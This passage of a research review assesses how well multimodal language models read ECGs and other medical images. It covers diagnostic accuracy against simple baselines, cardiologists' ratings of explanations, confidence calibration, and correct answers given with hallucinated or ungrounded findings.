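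*UniCoMTE* (2025) describes a similar tool. Experts who rated its edited ECGs found many of them clear, but found an example for left bundle branch block unhelpful. Both tools tested classifiers, which output only a label, so there was no written explanation to check.

*CARE-ECG* (2026) comes closer because it combines a written explanation with an account of how the prediction would change if the patient's physiology were different. But it changes latent factors, which are numbers inside the model that represent physiological states. A cardiologist cannot measure these on a tracing the way they can measure a QRS duration of 132 ms.

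No published study appears to have edited one feature of an ECG and checked whether a language model's diagnosis and explanation both changed as they should. ECG-RSI, the October 2026 training method, makes such edits and checks them by measurement. Its pairs of ECGs that differ in one finding would suit this test well, but its developers used them to train a model and then scored the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

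## Clinical studies: accuracy, cardiologists' ratings and effects on users

Language model developers ran most of the tests described so far, using ECGs from public collections. Doctors have run their own comparisons, usually with the chatbots that their colleagues and patients already use, and sometimes with ECGs from their own wards. These studies mostly score the diagnosis and ignore the reasons for it, but they show how often a model has a correct diagnosis to explain. For GEM and ECG-R1, cardiologists have also rated the explanations.

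### Seventy ECGs from a heart rhythm ward

The most detailed comparison is *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, by Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026). They used 70 ECGs from consecutive patients admitted to the heart rhythm ward of the University Medical Center Göttingen in the first half of June 2025. They removed each printout's machine-generated measurements and diagnosis, which a model could otherwise have copied. Two cardiologists read every ECG independently, agreed on 97.3% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion.

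In July and August 2025, the team asked ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 nine questions about each ECG. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 493 of 630 answers right (78.3%), and ChatGPT-4 did worst, with 438 (69.5%). The models missed most of the abnormalities, even though they answered most of the questions correctly.

| Finding | ECGs that had it, of 70 | Fewest found by any model | Most found by any model |
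|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| First-degree AV block | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Conduction block in the ventricles | 25 | 9 | 21 |
| Long QTc | 22 | 0 | 10 |
| Early atrial beats | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Early ventricular beats | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| ST changes that suggest ischaemia | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Abnormal QRS axis | 12 | 0 | 8 |

The highest numbers in the last column came with many false alarms. ChatGPT-4 found 21 of the 25 conduction blocks but also reported a block in 41 of the 45 ECGs without one. ChatGPT-5 found 8 of the 12 abnormal axes and wrongly reported 14 more.

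Paper speed may have contributed to ChatGPT-4's false alarms, but it can explain little of the overall result. Göttingen records ECGs at 50 mm per second, which makes every wave twice as wide on the page as it is at the usual 25 mm per second. A normal QRS complex of 90 ms is 4.5 mm wide on these printouts, which would mean 180 ms at the usual speed. The prompt stated the speed, but a model that ignored it would call nearly every QRS complex wide and nearly every PR interval long. ChatGPT-4 reported a long PR interval in only six of the 70 ECGs.

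The models did even worse at naming the type of block. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 each named it correctly in 11 of the 25 cases, and Claude Opus 4.1 in one. Telling left from right bundle branch block requires recognising the shape of the QRS complex in particular leads, so this result fits the poor scores for locating findings in the step-by-step exam.

### How a model can find nothing and score 80%

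The gap between respectable totals and missed abnormalities is a matter of arithmetic. Sensitivity is the share of ECGs with a finding in which the model reports it. Specificity is the share of ECGs without the finding in which the model correctly says it is absent. Accuracy combines the two according to how common the finding is:

accuracy = sensitivity × share of ECGs with the finding + specificity × share without it

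In Göttingen, 14 of the 70 ECGs (20%) had ST changes that suggested ischaemia. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 answered "no" for every ECG, so their accuracy was 80%, with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for the imbalance, so a model that always returns the same answer scores 50%. The table shows both measures for the question about ST changes. In January 2026, Soubh and colleagues tested the model in the last row, which was fine-tuned on ECG images.

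| Model | ST changes found, of 14 | Correct "no" answers, of 56 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 2 | 55 | 81.4% | 56.2% |
| Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 56 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3 | 43 | 65.7% | 49.1% |
| ECG-Instruct-Llama-3.2 | 13 | 10 | 32.9% | 55.4% |

ECG-Instruct-Llama found all but one of the patients with ST changes, but it also reported ST changes in 46 of the 56 patients without them, so its accuracy was by far the lowest, at 33%. Copilot's accuracy was 80%, but neither model would be much use to a doctor who needs to know which patients to treat urgently.

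The same calculation works for the whole test. Always choosing the most common answer gives 57 right answers on rhythm, 61 on AV block, 45 each on the presence and type of conduction block, 48 on QTc, 67 on early atrial beats, 60 on early ventricular beats, 56 on ST changes and 58 on the axis, for a total of 497 out of 630 (79%). This rule doesn't use the images, yet it gives four more right answers than ChatGPT-5 did. Soubh and colleagues also made this comparison and found that the rule did significantly better than every general model except ChatGPT-5.

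The general models' overall balanced accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 61.8%. PULSE, the oldest of the ECG-specific models discussed above, reached 64.4% with the same prompt and 69.2% with a short prompt that asked only for a brief cardiologist's impression. It was much better than the general models at identifying heart rhythms. Its published scores with the short prompt imply that it identified six of the nine cases of atrial fibrillation and eight of the ten ECGs with early ventricular beats.

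Even so, PULSE answered only 74.3% of the questions correctly with the short prompt, less than the 79% it would have scored by always giving the most common answers. In the step-by-step exam, it got 81% of the opening diagnoses right, where always answering "no" would have scored 55%. Soubh and colleagues suggest that hospital printouts differ from the images in PULSE's training and earlier tests, which included images that software drew from the signal. The two tests also asked about different conditions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that scores on public collections will carry over to a hospital ward.

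The sample of 70 ECGs is small, and each row of the first table is based on 25 cases or fewer. Detecting one more case of atrial fibrillation would have raised a model's sensitivity by 11 percentage points. Patients on a rhythm ward also have more abnormalities than most people who get an ECG. Always answering "no" would score even higher in a population with fewer abnormalities.

*Performance of Generalist Multimodal Large Language Models in 12-Lead ECG Interpretation*, a 2026 congress abstract by the same team, describes the same study, not a second one. It lists eight models, including Grok-4. The full paper leaves Grok-4 out because the platform providing it had sometimes sent the questions to ChatGPT-4 without telling the user.

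### Textbook ECGs give a kinder picture

*How well do large language models interpret ECGs?* (Kamalanathan, 2026), an abstract in the *European Heart Journal – Digital Health*, reports much better results. The study tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 70 ECGs from the six volumes of *Podrid's Real World ECGs*, a series of teaching cases. Two reviewers, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 7 against the textbook's diagnoses. Gemini averaged 6.09, ChatGPT 6.04 and Claude 5.41, and the differences were not statistically significant. All three had trouble with the axis and with bundle branch blocks.

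A score of 6 out of 7 is hard to reconcile with a model that finds only one in nine cases of atrial fibrillation. The scoring explains part of the difference, because a seven-point scale gives credit for partly correct readings and the Göttingen questions did not. Textbook authors also choose cases that show something clearly. And the books were on sale before these models existed, so some of the cases and their answers may have been in the training data. The abstract gives no way to separate these effects, and it cautiously describes the accuracy as "moderate but variable".

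*Multimodal large language models demonstrate consistently low accuracy for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), a larger study from the same Sydney hospital, seems to have reached a more negative conclusion. It was presented at the European Society of Cardiology congress on 29 August 2026 as a benchmark of 599 cases. The congress programme does not give the models, the reference standard or the scores, so the study is weak evidence for now.

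Question format also has a large effect in several older studies that Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026) review in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*. One version of GPT-4 answered up to 83.9% of multiple-choice ECG questions correctly. On 130 clinical ECGs, ChatGPT-4 matched the expert consensus in 31% of cases and Gemini in 26%. GPT-4o reached 83% when choosing between two classes and 41% when choosing among several diagnoses.

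### Five answers to the same ECG

Stelling and colleagues tested newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.3, Grok 4.1 and ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu. They used only 13 ECGs but asked each model about each ECG five times, in separate conversations. The questions covered heart rate and six features with fixed answer options.

Accuracy on the six features ranged from 52.3% for Claude to 64.9% for ERNIE. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 75.6%. The models were best at judging whether the QRS complex was wide (66% to 91%) and worst at the ST segment and T wave (20% to 42%), where always choosing the most common answer would have scored 61.5%. ChatGPT's heart rate estimates were off by an average of 14.8 beats per minute and Grok's by 46.7.

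The repeated runs are more informative than the accuracy. Stelling and colleagues measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if a model always gives the same answer to the same ECG and 0 if its answers to the same ECG match no more often than expected by chance, given its overall mix of answers. Claude had the highest average kappa, 0.73, and the lowest accuracy, so it often repeated the same wrong answer. ERNIE had the highest accuracy but an average kappa of 0.03.

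ERNIE's near-zero kappa means that its answers hardly depended on which ECG it received. It could still rank first because most of the ECGs were normal in most respects, which favours a model that leans towards normal answers. The result is like an unplanned version of the tests that swap one patient's recording for another's, and ERNIE seems to fail it. With 13 ECGs, the finding is only suggestive.

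Inconsistent answers are also evidence of poor grounding. If a model reports ST elevation in one conversation and a normal ST segment in the next for the same ECG, at least one statement is false, and a reader can tell this without seeing the tracing. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of good grounding, because a model can repeat the same error, as Claude did.

The reference standard is a weak point. The ECGs came with clinical interpretations, which the five authors then reviewed. All five have clinical experience of reading ECGs, but none lists a cardiology department as an affiliation. The models tested are nevertheless the newest general models in any of the clinical comparisons described here. In October 2026, the developers of ECG-RSI found that two later models answered 56% to 60% of single-choice ECG questions correctly, which suggests no sudden improvement in accuracy since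 April.

### Blocked arteries, with doctors for comparison

For a suddenly blocked coronary artery, angiography is a better reference than expert opinion because it can show the blockage. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) used 36 ECGs from patients sent for emergency angiography, 24 of whom had a blocked artery. Five emergency specialists, five residents, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro read all the ECGs in February 2026, given only the information that the patient had a moderate risk of a heart attack. Queen of Hearts, a neural network trained to detect blocked arteries, also read them all. It returns a classification and a score instead of a written argument.

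The table gives one decision per ECG. For the doctors, this is the majority vote of the five in each group, and for the language models, it is the majority of five runs.

| Reader | Blocked arteries found, of 24 | Correctly ruled out, of 12 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 8 | 86.1% |
| Emergency specialists | 16 | 11 | 75.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 11 | 66.7% |
| Emergency residents | 15 | 6 | 58.3% |
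| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 | 55.6% |

Most cases here are abnormal, so always answering "yes" would score 66.7%, the same as ChatGPT. ChatGPT, however, rarely raised a false alarm and missed nearly half of the blocked arteries.

The general models scored close to the doctors, and ChatGPT did better than the residents. With so few ECGs, the difference in overall accuracy between ChatGPT and Queen of Hearts was not statistically significant, although the difference in sensitivity was. The doctors probably struggled partly because the question was about a blocked artery "causing a STEMI", the classic heart attack with a raised ST segment, while the reference standard counted any blocked artery. Akar and colleagues note that the usual millimetre criteria for ST elevation identify only about 43% of blockages. Queen of Hearts had been trained to detect any blocked artery, so the comparison favoured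 it.

In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an older general model, on a larger set of 928 ECG images from Pakistan, of which 239 showed a heart attack. It was right 65.95% of the time, which is worse than the 74.2% it would have scored by answering "no heart attack" every time.

### The descriptions that nobody scored

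In the Göttingen study, Soubh and colleagues told six general models to go through all 12 leads of each ECG, identify the P wave, QRS complex and T wave in each lead, and describe their durations before giving nine answers. They also warned the models against "pattern-matching shortcuts". Across 70 ECGs, they made 420 requests for a full description, but they scored only the final answers and state that they did not measure hallucinations. Akar and colleagues likewise asked for a short summary of the rhythm, ST segments and T waves before each verdict, but analysed the verdict and the model's confidence in it.

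Grading only the label would give readings A and B of the invented ECG the same score. A correct "no" is even less informative, because a model can answer "no" after measuring every ST segment, measuring none, or describing ST elevation and then contradicting itself.

A wrong label also doesn't show which part of the reasoning failed. If the true PR interval is 210 ms, a model that measures it as 190 ms will miss the first-degree AV block, and so will a model that measures it correctly but doesn't apply the 200 ms limit. Both errors get the same score, although fixing the first requires more accurate measurement and fixing the second requires knowledge of the diagnostic criteria.

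In a 2025 study at the University of Tokyo Hospital, Seki, Kawazoe and colleagues examined how ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 described ECG images. The models made more errors when extracting features from the images and putting them into words than when stating background knowledge or drawing logical inferences. They often described the images incorrectly even when their final answer was correct.

That last result is the clinical evidence most relevant to right diagnoses with wrong reasons, because Seki and colleagues looked specifically at correct answers. The code-based check of Claude and Gemini also found many false statements, but it did not separate the explanations of correct answers from the rest. Both models that Seki and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may describe ECGs more accurately. Even so, the pattern matches the step-by-step exam, in which Gemini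 3 Flash nearly always chose the right finding to look for but often misjudged whether it was present.

### What cardiologists thought of GEM

GEM's developers asked cardiologists about its explanations twice. For the first version of their paper, Lan and colleagues showed cardiologists GEM's and GPT-4o's readings of the same ECGs. The cardiologists marked findings that exceeded their expectations of a clinical AI assistant and findings they disagreed with. Lan and colleagues printed six examples, all of complex heart conditions, and concluded that GEM often surpassed expectations.

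Six chosen examples can show that GEM can produce a good reading, but not how often it does. The paper does not report how many readings the cardiologists saw or how many disagreements they marked. The instructions also covered only the extremes, so a false but unremarkable statement could easily fall into neither category, especially if the cardiologist did not check it by measuring the ECG.

Showing GPT-4o's answer next to GEM's could also have made GEM look more reliable. GEM was trained on GPT-4o's explanations, so their answers would tend to contain the same kinds of claim. A cardiologist might reasonably take this agreement as evidence that GEM was right, even though it came from GEM's training.

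In their 2025 conference slides, Lan and colleagues describe a second, much larger evaluation. Eight board-certified cardiologists scored 200 of GEM's readings on seven scales from 1 to 5. The cardiologists also rated 200 training explanations by GPT-4o and 200 by DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Lan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's explanations were reliable and useful, that DeepSeek's were even better, and that GEM's readings matched what cardiologists expect.

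The comparison of GPT-4o with DeepSeek suggests that anyone building such a model can use a free model in place of a commercial one. It does less to address the worry about training explanations written from the report, because a model that inferred the diagnosis and added the findings that usually go with it would also match what cardiologists expect.

### How ECG-R1, GEM and PULSE compare

Jin and colleagues evaluated ECG-R1 on the same seven scales. They drew 100 cases at random from the test set and had four licensed cardiologists rate the readings independently. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

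| Scale | GPT-5.1 Instant | PULSE | GEM | ECG-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the analysis | 2.80 | 3.59 | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy of the analysis | 2.83 | 3.97 | 3.89 | 4.34 |
| Completeness | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.05 | 4.43 |
| Quality of reasoning | 2.80 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.48 |
| Novelty of findings | 2.46 | 2.94 | 2.82 | 3.25 |
| Clinical value | 2.66 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 4.38 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.66 | 3.90 | 3.84 | 4.38 |

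ECG-R1 scored highest on every scale. In the second row, which matters most for grounding, PULSE's short readings scored slightly higher than GEM's long ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that PULSE made fewer factual errors because it wrote less.

The cardiologists also found PULSE at least as valuable as GEM and were at least as satisfied with it. DeepSeek, the judge, had scored GEM more than 20 points higher than PULSE on both clinical fidelity and feature grounding. Like DeepSeek, the cardiologists rated GEM as more complete and better reasoned, but they apparently did not think this made its readings more useful. A developer who relied on the judge alone would have overestimated how useful the extra text was to doctors.

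How much the accuracy scores reveal about grounding depends on whether the cardiologists had the ECG tracings, which Jin and colleagues do not specify in their account of the method. The rating form asked whether the output contained "medical factual errors". A cardiologist can answer part of this from the text alone, for example by spotting a reading that confuses left and right axis deviation. But a rater without the ECG would have no reason to mark down a QRS duration of 172 ms in a patient with left bundle branch block, because that value is medically plausible and would be wrong only if it did not match the patient's tracing.

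The novelty scale has the same problem. It gives 5 points for "important new diagnoses or findings" that the clinician had not noticed. A hallucinated finding is always new, so a rater without the tracing could mistake it for a real one.

The account also doesn't report whether the raters knew which model had written each reading. Hiding the names would have helped only partly, because raters would soon learn to tell ECG-R1's six fixed steps from PULSE's few sentences. The method section mentions only GEM and ECG-R1, so it is unclear whether the same cardiologists rated PULSE and GPT-5.1 in the same sitting.

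Jin and colleagues also don't report a measure of agreement between the four raters. They give standard deviations, which show how far scores spread around the average, but don't say what they calculated them from. PULSE's accuracy score of 3.97 has a standard deviation of 0.10. Whole-number ratings with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.17, even if every rating was a 3 or a 4. If the raters used whole numbers, as the form implies, the 0.10 must be the standard deviation of a set of averages, perhaps one for each case or one for each cardiologist.

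It makes a large difference whether the standard deviations describe individual judgements or the four cardiologists' averages. ECG-R1's novelty score of 3.25 has a standard deviation of 1.78, close to the maximum of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to variation between raters. If the figure describes the cardiologists' averages, some of them gave ECG-R1 close to full marks for novelty and others close to the minimum. On accuracy, ECG-R1 leads GEM by 0.45 points, with standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.89. That lead is solid if it comes from hundreds of separate judgements, but much less so if it comes from four raters who used the scale differently.

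The ratings are still useful. Four practising doctors rated ECG-R1 above GEM on all seven scales, and ECG-R1 also scored higher on most of the scales used by the language-model judges. The doctors rated GPT-5.1 far below the ECG-specific models, which fits its low diagnostic accuracy. None of the scales measures faithfulness, and a rater could not have judged it from a finished text.

### From rating a reading to relying on it

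A cardiologist who rates a reading 4 out of 5 for clinical value is predicting that it would help. Whether it does depends on how a doctor uses it, and above all on whether the doctor notices when it is wrong. Akar and colleagues had the doctors and the models read the ECGs separately, so their results show how much the influence of one on the other could matter, but not what that influence would have been.

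The five specialists' majority vote was right for 27 of the 36 ECGs, and Gemini 3 Pro was right for 20. If the specialists had always deferred to Gemini, their total would have fallen by seven, to 20. If they had deferred only when Gemini was right and they were wrong, it could have risen by up to nine, to as many as 36. Gemini's effect on their accuracy would therefore depend on how well they could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

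Gemini's stated confidence would not have helped them. Its average was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Akar and colleagues summarise this with the Brier score, which squares the distance between the stated probability and the truth. A correct answer given with 93% confidence costs 0.07² = 0.005, and a wrong one costs 0.93² = 0.865. For a model that is right 55.6% of the time, the average is

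0.556 × 0.005 + 0.444 × 0.865 = 0.39

which is close to the 0.40 that they report. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so Gemini's confidence was worse than an admission of ignorance. ChatGPT was less sure of itself, at 75.1% when right and 72.7% when wrong, but a gap of two points is too small for a doctor to use.

Asking again would help a little more, because the two models often changed their answers to the same ECG (kappas between 0.24 and 0.49 across five runs), and a doctor who saw two different answers would know to be careful. Few doctors in an emergency department have time for this. Emergency guidelines allow ten minutes from first contact to record an ECG and recognise a heart attack, and in Göttingen ChatGPT-5 took a median of four and a half minutes to begin its answer.

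That leaves the explanation as the doctor's main way to tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones. This works only if false findings accompany wrong diagnoses more often than correct ones, and if the doctor checks the findings. The evidence on the first condition is discouraging, since Seki and colleagues found that false descriptions were common with correct answers too. A doctor who rejected every reading with a false finding would discard many correct diagnoses. On the second condition, the two cardiologists who reviewed explanations by Cheng's model probably accepted the reasoning behind at least 13 wrong answers in 100, even though they were working without time pressure.

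Ratings cannot replace an experiment in which doctors make the decisions. Such an experiment would give doctors the same tracings with different readings, including some that the researchers know are wrong.

| What the doctor gets with the tracing | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| No reading | The doctor's own accuracy |
| A wrong diagnosis without reasons | How often a wrong label misleads |
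| The same wrong diagnosis with false findings that fit it | Whether reasons make the error more convincing or easier to catch |
| A right diagnosis with false findings | Whether the doctor notices them, and whether they undermine trust in a correct answer |

The case in the third row could raise or lower a doctor's trust in the reading. False findings that fit the diagnosis make it seem better supported, but they also give the doctor something specific to check, which a diagnosis alone does not. A doctor who looks for ST elevation in V2 and finds none has a good reason to reject the whole reading.

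The fourth row corresponds to reading B, which gives a QRS duration of 172 ms and places the notches in the wrong leads. A doctor who checked both statements and a doctor who checked neither would give the same diagnosis, complete left bundle branch block. The researchers could tell these doctors apart only by also asking about the findings.

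## Right answers on wrong grounds in other medical images

Researchers have also looked for false reasons behind correct answers in models that interpret chest X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They used some test designs that the ECG studies have not yet tried, and a few of their exam questions include ECGs.

### Chest X-rays with planted cues

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation mentions what changed its answer. They asked six proprietary and open-source models questions about chest X-rays, then made controlled changes to the text or the image, including planted cues.

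Suppose a model answers that an X-ray shows no fluid around the lungs. A researcher then adds to the question that a colleague suspects fluid, and the model changes its answer to yes. Apart from random variation between runs, only the added sentence can have caused the change. An explanation that cites a blurred lung border without mentioning the colleague would be unfaithful, even if the border is blurred.

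Moll and colleagues scored the explanations on causal attribution (whether they identify what influenced the answer), clinical fidelity and confidence. The proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and the open-source models 1.4%, although some open-source models matched the proprietary ones on final-answer accuracy. The gap on clinical fidelity was much smaller (36.1% against 31.7%). Even when an explanation mentioned a planted cue, the rest of it was not necessarily grounded in the X-ray.

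The attribution scores are also the most reliable of the three. Moll and colleagues compared their evaluator's scores with those of four radiologists. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two raters rank everything in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Tau-b was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. Without ties, the evaluator and radiologists would have ordered about 84%, 69% and 55% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. All three values fell within the range of agreement among the radiologists, so some of them must have barely agreed with each other about confidence.

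The design would work for ECGs. The obvious cue is the diagnosis that the machine prints on the page, which Soubh and colleagues removed. A study could leave it in place, make it wrong on some ECGs, and measure how often a model adopts the machine's diagnosis and whether its reading mentions this. None of the ECG studies described above did so. Moll and colleagues found that cues in the text shifted explanations more than cues in the image, but a printed diagnosis is text inside an image, so its effect is hard to predict from their result.

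*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a test that changes one clinical attribute in the model's written reasoning, instead of changing the input, and checks whether the answer changes to match. For an ECG, that could mean changing "148 ms" to "96 ms" and asking for the diagnosis again. The result depended most on how the edited reasoning was inserted and where it stood in the context. A model may therefore follow an edited finding because of its position, even if the original diagnosis did not depend on that finding. The same doubt applies to Gemini 3 Flash, whose final decisions in the step-by-step ECG exam followed the findings that the exam had supplied.

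### Physicians review the reasons behind correct answers

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known review of this kind. It is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could take images, in October 2023 and March 2024. The team, which is not the one that developed ECG-R1, used 207 Image Challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which are public quiz questions with a picture and five possible answers. GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step. Nine physicians from different specialties checked each part against the journal's own explanation.

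GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, while the physicians did so 77.8% of the time without reference material and 95.2% with it. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers, or about 60 of 169, had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

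The true rate could be higher, since a stronger panel might have found more flaws. Physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly tended to find more of them (a rank correlation of 0.917 across the specialties). Most questions had only one reviewer. When a second physician checked 34 of them, agreement on the image descriptions was moderate (kappa of 0.47).

Only 13 of the 207 questions were about cardiology, so the 35.5% figure is not an estimate for ECGs. However, Seki and colleagues found much the same pattern when ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 described ECGs.

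Some of GPT-4V's explanations held up. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, a 2025 study, describes a case in which the model diagnosed a pulmonary infarction (lung tissue that has lost its blood supply) and cited an X-ray sign called Hampton hump. Without the X-ray, it diagnosed bacterial pneumonia instead. The original diagnosis therefore depended on the X-ray, but not necessarily on the hump.

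The closest later replication used the Japanese board examination for radiologists, whose questions are not public. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists rate how well four models described the images in 94 questions. The radiologists did not know which model wrote each answer. A description counts as poor in the table below if its average rating was 2.5 or less out of 5.

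In Miki and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 gave 19 wrong answers and 34 poor descriptions, so at least 15 of the poor descriptions accompanied correct answers. Miki and colleagues do not report the exact number.

| Model | Correct answers, of 94 | Poor descriptions, of 94 | Correct answers with poor descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 35 | At least 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | At least 15 |
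| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | At least 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | At least 2 |

At least a fifth of GPT-5.1's correct answers therefore came with a poor description of the image. Across the four models, 47 of the 109 poor descriptions included a lesion that did not exist, and 37 gave a real lesion the wrong location or characteristics.

One question produced errors similar to the misplaced notches in reading B. It showed a cyst on a pregnant woman's left ovary, with a nodule in its wall that was the main reason to suspect cancer. All four models correctly chose a benign endometriotic cyst. However, GPT-5.1 placed the cyst on the right ovary, and neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude mentioned the nodule. Only Gemini 3 Pro explained why the nodule was probably harmless.

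Gemini 3 Pro gave 13 poor descriptions, far fewer than the 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out eight months earlier. ECG readings do not seem to have improved as much. The code-based check by Xu and colleagues verified only about two thirds of the ECG findings from a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had radiologists check the reasoning of five models on 198 image questions. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, almost always recognised the type of scan and the part of the body. They identified the abnormality in 68.2% to 88.4% of cases and its location in 84.8% to 95.5%.

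Oddly, all five models did better on location than on the abnormality itself. Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, got credit for the location in 168 answers but for the abnormality in only 135. So in at least 33 answers, Yuanbao correctly located an abnormality it had not identified. Perhaps the question revealed the location, or the radiologists accepted a rough one. The order was reversed in the ECG exam, where ECG-R1 was much better at recognising a finding than at locating it. Naming a lobe of the lung requires less precision than naming V6 and the right stretch of the tracing, so good localisation in radiology is little reason to expect it in ECG readings.

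None of these reviews covers a model released after December 2025.

### Questions answered without the image

Many medical image questions can be answered from their text alone. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from quiz questions in the journals NEJM and JAMA. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, substituted blank images in 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors. Miki and colleagues included a run without images, as did Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*. The table also includes *JMed48k* (2026), which draws on Japanese licensing examinations, and *PathoJev* (2026), which presents two sizes of a model for tissue images.

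| Source and questions | Model | With image (%) | Without image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
| Gu and colleagues, JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Felizzi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8 | 77.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, NEJM | o4-mini-high | 94.0 | 92.5 |
| Miki and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 85.3 | 74.3 |
| *JMed48k*, radiology | Proprietary models | 77.3 | 68.1 |
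| *PathoJev*, PathVQA | PathoJev-27B | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| *PathoJev*, PathVQA | PathoJev-9B | 94.6 | 62.1 |

The last column measures how well a model does without the image, not how much it uses the image when it has one. The two sizes of PathoJev are almost equally accurate with images, but the larger one is 24 points ahead without them. The larger model may read the slides just as well as the smaller one and also be better at guessing from the question.

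A large drop in accuracy can also mislead. In the Italian test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most, from 83.2% to 55.3%, which Felizzi and colleagues interpret as the strongest visual grounding of the four models. But they also report that the drop was largely due to GPT-4o refusing to answer without an image. Refusing is the right response, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o reads images better than the other models.

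The answer options are part of the explanation. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of them right without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones, its score fell to exactly 20%. GPT-5 had apparently learned which answers tend to appear together, or remembered some of the published questions. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) similarly reports that models scored above chance when given only the answer options.

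Better questions largely prevent models from answering correctly without the image. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions on CT and MRI scans, models that were not shown the image scored close to chance. Any accuracy above chance came mostly from cautious guessing. MedGemma-4B, for example, often chose "no pathology seen".

ECG diagnoses look better than many of these results, since GEM and ECG-R1 fell to about chance in the step-by-step exam when they had no ECG. But that exam includes no description of the patient, while the journal quizzes and state examinations often include one. In a hospital, a model might receive symptoms and history along with the ECG, and could then answer from those.

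Felizzi and colleagues give an example from the Italian examination, in which one question showed an ECG with complete AV block, where no impulses from the atria reach the ventricles. GPT-5-mini gave the correct answer, a pacemaker. When a blank image replaced the ECG, it gave the same answer and still described a slow heartbeat with the atria beating faster than the ventricles. These findings are typical of complete AV block, but GPT-5-mini cannot have taken them from the blank image. For another question, about a heart attack in the front wall of the heart, several models given a blank image described ECG findings that matched one or other of the answer options. Felizzi and colleagues do not count how often this happened.

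Readers can't reliably detect such explanations by their style. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large public set of chest X-ray questions, without the images. On questions held back from training, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Its explanations were comparable to the reference explanations, and sometimes indistinguishable from them. In *CheXthought* (2026), researchers asked four models to interpret a chest X-ray without supplying one, and every reply reported disease.

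A detailed checklist can show when a model's answer is right but its reasons are not. *OpenMedReason* (2026) scores each explanation against a list of points for that image. When the images were replaced with blank ones, the accuracy of five models fell by roughly 25%, but their explanation scores fell by 30% to 51%. Scores for medical knowledge fell least, because a model can recall textbook facts without a picture. The references in most ECG rubrics are too brief for this kind of scoring, so an ECG version would need a list of the findings in each recording.

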